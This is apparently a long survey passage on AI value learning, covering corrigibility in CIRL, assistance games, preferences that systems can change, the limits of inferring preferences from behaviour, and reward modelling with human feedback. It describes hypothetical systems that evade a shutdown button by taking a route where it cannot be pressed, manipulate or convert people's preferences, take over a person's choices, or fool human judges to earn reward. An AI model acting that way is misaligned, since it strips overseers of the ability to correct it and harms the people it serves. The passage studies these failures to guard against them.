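The model assumes that a reward θ exists, that it doesn't change, and that the human knows it. It also assumes that the machine's hypotheses include the true reward and a correct model of how the human acts on it. Suppose Ruth helped Tom because she had promised to, but every hypothesis assigns value only to places and music. A machine that watches her for years will become confident in whichever hypothesis fits best, even though none of them gives any value to promises.

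*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such an error affects the off switch. Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programming mistake has flipped a sign, so the robot's formula for the risky action is 2 + 52θ.

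The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but this doesn't help. Its formula values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1, so nothing the human does can change its choice. The true value is −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases bring in at most 2, so no human strategy makes the robot worth running. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference, because the robot's formula always gives carrying on a higher expected value than shutting down.

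Carey then makes the robot obey the button by design. The human can now ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot does something else. This yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. But if the robot can reach the same bad outcome by a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty robot will take that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down also fails, because a robot with the correct formula will then shut itself down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works if the detour reduces its reward. This fails if the detour increases its reward even slightly, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

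He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", because people need the button most when something else has gone wrong, and the theorems hold only if the relevant parts of the system are right. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and he thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

A robot can also be impossible to correct when the true goal is among its hypotheses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already in place. The person wants shape A, which needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

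The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, so it expects someone who wants A to always place the block at the side and someone who wants B to do so half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, its probability after seeing a block at the side is 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the robot still thinks B is more likely and puts the last block on top, which completes B. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot completes B by adding one at the side. Whenever b starts below 1/3, the person has no move that leads to A. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect builder.

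The remedy is a robot that expects the person to be teaching. Someone who wants B has a reason to place the block on top, because that move can't be mistaken for A. A block at the side then becomes good evidence for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives an optimal solution. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will go wrong with people who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot responds more readily to human cues whether or not the assumption is accurate, which gives people more control over the outcome. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

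### Preferences that the machine can change

In CIRL, θ is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Russell, a co-author, had already warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system optimized to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would currently score the first conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead should therefore convert him. Adding Bob's current outlook to the state, as a designer might add Ruth's promise, would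 make the prediction more accurate, but it wouldn't settle whether to use his original view or his changed one to score the outcome.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question. Four of them show the range:

| Whose reward counts | Why it sounds reasonable | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | He is the one living through it | The system converts him if it plans far enough ahead |
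| Bob at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system converts him at once |
| Bob at the start | The system gains nothing by changing his mind | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| Every possible Bob, who must all prefer the action to doing nothing | Nobody is worse off by his own standards | The system does nothing |

Scoring by a person's initial reward can even cause the person to change their mind. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original wish will push him into poetry and keep him there. Each of the remaining four proposals still allows harmful influence, keeps the system so close to inaction that it is of little use, or needs someone to decide in advance which version of the person is the right one.

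The researchers chose the numbers in these toy examples to find cases where each objective fails, and toy examples are enough for that. They also assumed that the system knows every version of the person's reward and what causes the changes, so better reward learning would not remove the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

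In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people construct many of their preferences through interaction. They cite research showing that people's stated preferences vary with whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options, and that people often come to value an option more after choosing it. If so, when a robot in an assistance game asks a question to learn θ, the question may change θ. Kanwal and Tran want alignment research to study how systems influence people's preferences over time, and which kinds of influence people would endorse on reflection.

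### Russell's defence and the problem of scale

In *Human Compatible*, Russell turned assistance games into a general proposal with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He meant "preferences" to include everything a person might care about, however far in the future, so kindness and loyalty count as well as coffee. This broad definition answers the complaint that the approach is about selfish tastes, but not the objection that a ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them.

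Russell also responded to Dewey's worry about RL agents that seize control of their reward. He distinguished the reward signal from the actual reward. In an assistance game, the signal is only evidence of how well things are going for the person, so a robot that tampers with it loses information and gains no actual reward.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who class CIRL as a preferentist method, credit Russell with raising several of their own concerns, including preference change, antisocial preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. Russell granted that people may not know their own preferences, and gave the example of a fruit he had never tried. In CIRL, by contrast, the human knows θ from the start. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even when values are learned from large numbers of people, someone still has to decide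 whose behaviour to learn from, and that what people do can't by itself establish what they ought to do.

Work since the book has dealt mostly with computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) had already presented an exponentially faster way to solve CIRL games, which also works when the human isn't fully rational. Researchers had still solved only games with fewer than 20 possible goals before *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The reward is 1 for each block that brings the building closer to the plan and −1 for each wrong block.

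A standard RL algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' method separates predicting the person's goal from choosing what to do, and it searches ahead through possible moves. Working alone, a simulated human completed 71% of the house on average with 200 actions. With the assistant's help, the simulated human needed only 158 actions, and the pair completed 80%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When one participant removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other blocks above it.

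Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace RLHF with assistance games for training language models. RLHF rewards an assistant for what human judges approve of, so the assistant can earn a higher reward by fooling them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal. The main assumption is that the person has a fixed goal and knows what it is. Their experiment guarantees this, because the goal is a particular house that the person can see and that never changes.

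They also stress that an assistant needs an accurate model of how people act on their goals, and they built theirs partly by imitating human players. Their model takes the goal as an input, which works in Minecraft because the researchers supply the plan. Nobody can supply such a plan for a person's values, so a machine would have to infer both the values and how the person acts on them from the same behaviour.

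## Behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning can work out what people want only by assuming something about how they act on their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a machine that has no such assumption and must infer both a person's goals and their mistakes from the same behaviour. They proved that every possible reward then fits the behaviour perfectly. They also argued that preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, doesn't remove it.

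### Any reward fits any behaviour

Nadia's office puts out cake and fruit every afternoon, and she always takes the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann split an explanation of behaviour like hers into two parts. The reward R represents what she wants, and gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p represents how she turns what she wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. It is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

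The machine in their model has more information than any real observer. It is told how the environment works and what Nadia would do in every state, including those she will never encounter. Testing her with tolls, which can narrow down a rational person's reward, would therefore give it no new information.

For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. A planner that always returns "take the cake" is compatible with a reward of 1 for cake, a reward of −1 for cake and a reward that depends only on the weather.

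Nobody thinks that people have planners like this, but the machine needs a reason to rule them out, and the behaviour doesn't supply one. To update its beliefs about the reward, the machine has to know how likely the behaviour would be under each reward:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

How strongly behaviour supports a given reward function is undefined until someone specifies P(p), the probability of each planner. Suppose a machine's model includes only two planners, one that always picks the best option and one that always picks the worst, and starts with a 50% probability that Nadia likes cake and a 50% probability that she dislikes it. If the planner that picks the best has a probability of 99%, seeing her take the cake raises the probability that she likes it to 99%. If each planner has a probability of 50%, the probability that she likes cake stays at 50% however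 often she takes it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without some further premise.

They also ask how badly a machine could do if it acted without knowing the reward. A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. Using a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. This is because a policy's regrets under a reward R and its negative −R add up to the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies under R, so one of the two must be at least half of that gap.

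For example, a machine has to bring Nadia either cake or fruit. Its worst mistake is to bring something worth −1 when the other option is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret in that case is 1, and no other way of choosing has a better worst case. A machine with good grounds for thinking that Nadia likes cake would expect to do much better than this worst case, but the theorem shows that those grounds can't come from her behaviour alone.

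### Three explanations of the cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function that are compatible with any policy. The first pairs an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. The second pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

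| Planner | Reward for taking the cake | What this implies about Nadia | What a machine serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | She likes cake and acts rationally | Bring cake |
| Indifferent | 0 | She doesn't care about cake and takes it compulsively | Nothing in particular |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | She hates cake and perversely takes it every time | Hide the cake |

The greedy pair looks sensible in this example only because the example is small. Applied to Nadia's whole life, it implies that she has never made a mistake. If she misses a train or hits her thumb with a hammer, the pair assigns that a reward of 1. We want an explanation in which she likes the cake, didn't mean to hit her thumb, and would perhaps rather eat less sugar than she does.

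The same ambiguity affects judgments about manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can change how a person acts, through means such as manipulative advertising or, in an extreme case, brain surgery. Afterwards the person behaves as if maximizing some new reward. The person could be rational and want different things in the new situation, or could want the same things as before but have had their planning overridden by the machine. Only the second description counts as manipulation, but both predict the same behaviour.

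A machine that gives the innocent description even a small probability may have a reason to manipulate the person. It can choose which new reward the person will appear to have, and it may choose one extremely easy to satisfy. If the person was not fully rational before the manipulation, the machine also gains by taking over and making the person's choices better. Armstrong and Mindermann call this takeover the darker side of the off-switch game's argument that a robot should bypass a supervisor who makes too many mistakes.

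### Why simpler explanations do not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. A machine could do the same when choosing among combinations of planners and rewards. The standard formal measure of a hypothesis's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in that program.

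A program for any compatible pair of planner and reward can't be much shorter than the shortest program for Nadia's policy, because adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy. A program for a degenerate pair doesn't have to be much longer than that shortest program. The indifferent pair, for example, needs only the program for the policy, the instruction "ignore the reward and do this", and a reward of zero. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

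Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If a planner p and reward function R are compatible with a policy, so are −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats any reward as its negative. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other. A theory that correctly identifies Nadia's loves, fears and characteristic mistakes therefore has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she hates everything she actually loves and systematically acts against her own interests.

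Armstrong and Mindermann prove both claims on the condition that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that operations such as applying a planner or inserting a minus sign need only short programs. Without this condition, someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Nadia has the one-character program "0" and all others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. The proofs also allow small differences in length. A difference of ten bits would make one twin about 1,000 times as probable as the other, but the shorter twin need not be the sensible one.

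They don't prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they label this a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would come close to solving the original problem. They offer several arguments instead:

- A sensible pair has to contain exact information about every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to specify the size of each such effect.
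- This information goes beyond what is in the policy. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.
- Philosophers and economists have tried for a very long time to find a simple rule that leads from behaviour to preferences, and have failed.

If the sensible pair needed only 100 more bits than a degenerate one, it would be about 10³⁰ times less probable under the simplicity prior. The argument from past failure is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call it indicative rather than a proof. The evidence that people disagree mostly concerns fine judgments, and hardly anyone would disagree about whether Nadia meant to hit her thumb. However, the main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the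 simplest, its twin would be about as simple, and a machine that acted on the twin would do the opposite of what Nadia wants.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. If we count running time as well as length, the greedy pair seems slow, because finding the best action means running the policy once for each possible action. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly more efficient program avoids these repeated runs. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

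They conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as roughly rational or which goals are plausible, that observation alone can't supply. Every IRL method already makes some. For example, assuming that people are optimal or Boltzmann-rational rules out the anti-greedy planner from the start. The practical questions are how well these assumptions fit people and how much damage a poor fit does.

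### Systematic mistakes

Boltzmann rationality allows only for random mistakes, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, human errors are systematic. People misjudge small probabilities, respond to how a question is framed, and repeat the same mistakes. If Nadia wants to eat less sugar but gives in and eats cake nine afternoons out of ten, someone fitting a Boltzmann model to her behaviour would infer that she prefers to eat it, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen that inference.

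Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say she underestimated the work. A model that treats errors as noise can't distinguish this from the possibility that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Building in the wrong bias can be worse. If the machine assumes she cares too much about immediate pleasures, it may infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

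*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models particular biases and infers them together with the preferences. Its agents may have false beliefs, for instance that a closed restaurant is open. They may also discount hyperbolically, valuing an outcome d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind on day 30.

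In one example, a person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A "naive" walker sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A "sophisticated" walker foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model calculates how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error is, given the route.

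The hardest test used three walks. The walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. A model without temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for a single walk, after seeing earlier walks suggesting that the walker preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

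These figures are better evidence that people find the walks ambiguous than that the model is right, since 54% is within the margin of error of an even split. The walkers were fictional, so the model could be checked only against other people's judgments, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. The 59% also depends on the model's prior for random error, and rises if researchers give large errors a lower prior probability. The model includes only planners that try to get what the walker wants, which excludes the perverse planner that hates cake and always takes it.

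A bias can help a machine infer a person's preferences if the machine knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a possible reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal the preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. The machine can infer the preference from this choice only if it already knows that the person is an optimist.

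### Learning the biases from data

Researchers don't know all human biases, so they could have a neural network learn the planner as well as the rewards, but by the theorem this requires further assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested which assumptions would be enough. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One method also assumed that the machine knows the true rewards in some tasks, so it could learn the planner there and apply it elsewhere. Another assumed that the person is close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

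Shah and colleagues simulated people in randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated people were optimal, tempted by nearby rewards (in a naive and a sophisticated version), short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then computed the optimal plan for the inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it obtained, averaged over all types.

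| What the method assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| A nearly optimal person, with adjustments for bias | 86.4% |
| A Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| A perfectly optimal person | 67.0% |
| Only that the person plans the same way in similar tasks | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the initial training on a perfect planner, the network learned almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour better. For an optimal simulated person in new grids with the same rewards, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started close to optimal. Choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one with the almost worthless rewards.

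Learning the planner also reduced performance, because a neural network plans only approximately. When the person acted optimally, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. But the exact algorithm obtained only 8.7% when the person was Boltzmann-rational. They recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases. They concede that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, and that all their demonstrators were simulated.

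### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses this for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. If the machine assumes that people are optimal, any deviation from optimal behaviour can make it infer the wrong reward. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best action more often than any other. Many imperfect people meet this condition, but Nadia does not if she is trying to eat less sugar and usually fails.

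A stricter requirement is that the inferred reward should rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones. Under this requirement, the Boltzmann model tolerates only one kind of error, a wrong estimate of how random the person's choices are. Such an error multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which is harmless only when the machine has nothing else to compare them with. In the toll example in the section on inverse reinforcement learning, the machine compared them with a toll of fixed size that it did not infer, so the assumed randomness determined whether the person should pay.

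Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the discount factor, or in the probabilities of where each action leads, can cause a large error in the inferred reward under any standard model of behaviour. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1. For any two discount factors, however close together, there are cases where the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from the true one, which means that the two are nearly unrelated.

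The reason is that reward shaping is sure to preserve behaviour only at the discount factor used to construct it. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 receives a reward of 1 for each day in state A and 0 for each day in B, so they stay in A. A machine wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89. One reward that fits the behaviour on this assumption is the true reward with a potential of −1,000 added to B:

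| Move | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Go from A to B | 1 | −889 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 110 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 1,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, staying in A is worth about 9 under the inferred reward, and moving to B permanently is worth 1. With the person's actual discount factor of 0.9, the same reward makes staying in A worth 10 and moving to B worth 101. A machine that later learned the right discount factor but kept the inferred reward would wrongly send the person to B.

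A sensible prior would make rewards with odd numbers like 889 and 1,000 unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards may avoid some of the negative results, but the restricted set would still have to contain the true reward. They also prove that for a large class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, a tiny change in observed behaviour can make the inferred reward as wrong as possible by their measure. One reason is that the measure ignores how much a person cares. Someone who very slightly prefers cake behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers fruit, but their rankings are opposites. Mixing up these two people would do little harm, so the largest distances don't always correspond to the worst outcomes.

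Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely between studies, so an IRL model could realistically use the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that IRL can't guarantee a good inference in that case, but they don't show how often it goes wrong with real people. They recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

### Confusing means with ends

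A machine can also infer the wrong preferences from people who make no mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is a terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to it. In RL terms, the state of eating vegetables has a high value, because good things follow from it, but a low reward.

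Marklund and colleagues show that a machine that rewards the means as well as the end can do the opposite of what a person would do. Their example has three states in a cycle. The common state has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The terminal goal has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. The agent can go straight from the instrumental state to the goal, or stay in the instrumental state.

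Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and yields 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the cycle yields 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 5 per step. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

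More generally, they say that a learned reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its zero and unit, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

where r is the true reward and V_* is the value of each state to an agent that acts optimally. For any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent ends up with the worst average if M is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave.

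The error arises naturally when people compare short sequences of events. People consider where each sequence leads, but standard reward learning assumes they add up only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and single-step sequences from the same state, the method learns the value function, up to a constant. With longer sequences it learns a mixture of reward and value.

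Unlike shaping bonuses, which cancel out, a learned reward that mistakes a means for an end gives the agent more reward at every step it spends on the means. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents to play Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The game is the main evidence from a real learning system. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which might keep asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute without ever building up to a cure. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever a high-reward state is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding one is easy to revisit. They also expect a well-meaning provider to notice and fix the therapist's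 behaviour, although a different instrumental goal might then cause the same problem.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and usually agree. Nobody who watches Nadia for a week concludes that she hates cake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as support for their result. Since their theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find a minimal set of such assumptions and learn the rest from data. If so, inferring preferences still depends on those assumptions, and reading people well means agreeing with others who share them. When cultures disagree about whether someone acted rationally, further observation won't determine which of them is right.

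Another proposal is resource rationality, the idea that many human errors come from making good use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines use this idea as a prior over planners, favouring explanations in which a person pursues goals sensibly with limited computation. This prior gives a reason to reject the anti-greedy planner, which would use computation to compare the options and then take the worst one. They say that, unlike a simplicity prior, it "may avoid" the ambiguity. They present resource rationality as a forgiving standard that gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought.

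Under this proposal, a normative standard has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a stronger version, which explains biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They objected that it seems extremely difficult to apply and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they are not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version is less vulnerable to the second objection because it makes no claim about ancestral goals. But someone still has to specify which computations are demanding for people. Nadia's choice of cake could be a habit that saves her the trouble of deciding, in which case it reveals little about what she likes.

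Evidence other than behaviour could help identify preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently, and she chooses to call instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. These rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Examining her decision process could distinguish the two, because it uses the cards in one case and Bob's confidence in the other. This requires knowing what the parts of the process represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

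Text is the most plentiful source of human assumptions, because people constantly write about what they want, what they regret and why others behave as they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models, which learn from this text, may have picked up approximate versions of thick concepts such as helpfulness and honesty. A machine could use these concepts to interpret people's choices. In 2024, they judged that language models would be poor models of humans on their own, partly because the models had limited ability to combine concepts, and proposed using them inside a more structured model of human decisions.

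Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to text too. A planner that hates cake and always takes it could also write "I love cake". Text helps because it records many people's judgments about what counts as a mistake. These judgments supply the normative assumptions that choices lack. To use them, a machine's designers have to assume the judgments are mostly correct and decide whose to trust when they conflict. If the machine asks Nadia whether she likes cake, it has to assume she knows and will answer truthfully.

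## Human feedback turns comparisons into a reward

A machine can ask Nadia which of two things is better instead of inferring what she likes from what she takes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this on a large scale. People compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. RL then trains another model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method began as a solution to an engineering problem. RL algorithms had become very good at maximizing a reward, but most useful tasks don't come with one.

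### Backflips and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its designers would have to write a reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could often score well on a simple formula without doing what they wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning would help if a person could demonstrate the task, but nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, though people can recognize a good one.

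Christiano and colleagues had practical motives, but they also cite Bostrom's and Russell's worries about machines whose objectives don't match human values. They describe their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in a simulated world and adjusts its policy to raise its predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit all the answers so far. The system leaves out the pairs that the person couldn't compare. This loses little when the clips show a robot, but in a decision about emigrating, it would remove exactly the cases where a person can't rank the options.

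Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then took three to five seconds per comparison. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, but in one the agent never passed the first level |
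| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, with no true reward to compare against |

The agents received feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing would cost about $25.

The timing of the feedback mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

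In most of these experiments, the game or simulator supplied a score that served as the true reward, and the researchers hid it from the agent. The results are therefore good evidence that comparisons can replace an existing reward. The backflips are closer to an ordinary human goal, but the researchers gave the feedback for them themselves.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and assumes that a person chooses A over B with probability

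$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to a pair of options. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. A video clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each step.

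Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen option much higher than the rejected one, and large when it does the reverse. Suppose 73% of raters choose answer A over answer B. If the model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss falls to 0.58, but with a gap of 3 it rises to 0.86, because the loss on the 27% of comparisons that favoured B becomes large. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the observed share, which gives a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0.

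The gap also depends on the assumed error rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some errors even when the difference is obvious. With that assumption, the same 73% implies a gap of about 1.13.

Two very different groups of people could produce this result. In one, everyone leans mildly towards A and would choose it 73 times out of 100. In the other, 73% of people would always choose A and 27% would always choose B. The reward model learns a gap of 1.0 from both. An assistant that always gives answer A serves everyone in the first group reasonably well, but it gives 27% of the second group an answer they would never choose, and the Bradley–Terry model treats their choices as noise.

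Asking the same people again would distinguish the groups, but that costs money. For this reason, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected only one contractor's label for most of their comparisons.

### Reward modelling as a research direction

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a general approach, based on this technique, to creating agents that behave as their users intend. They split the problem into learning what to achieve, using a reward model, and learning how to achieve it, using RL.

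Leike and colleagues base their case on two assumptions. The first is that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They find this plausible because most people can learn the intentions of others, and because machine learning copes well with concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Reviewing a research paper, for example, is usually easier than writing one. When even evaluation is too hard, as with a whole novel, they propose training simpler assistants to help the user judge by summarizing the plot or checking the prose.

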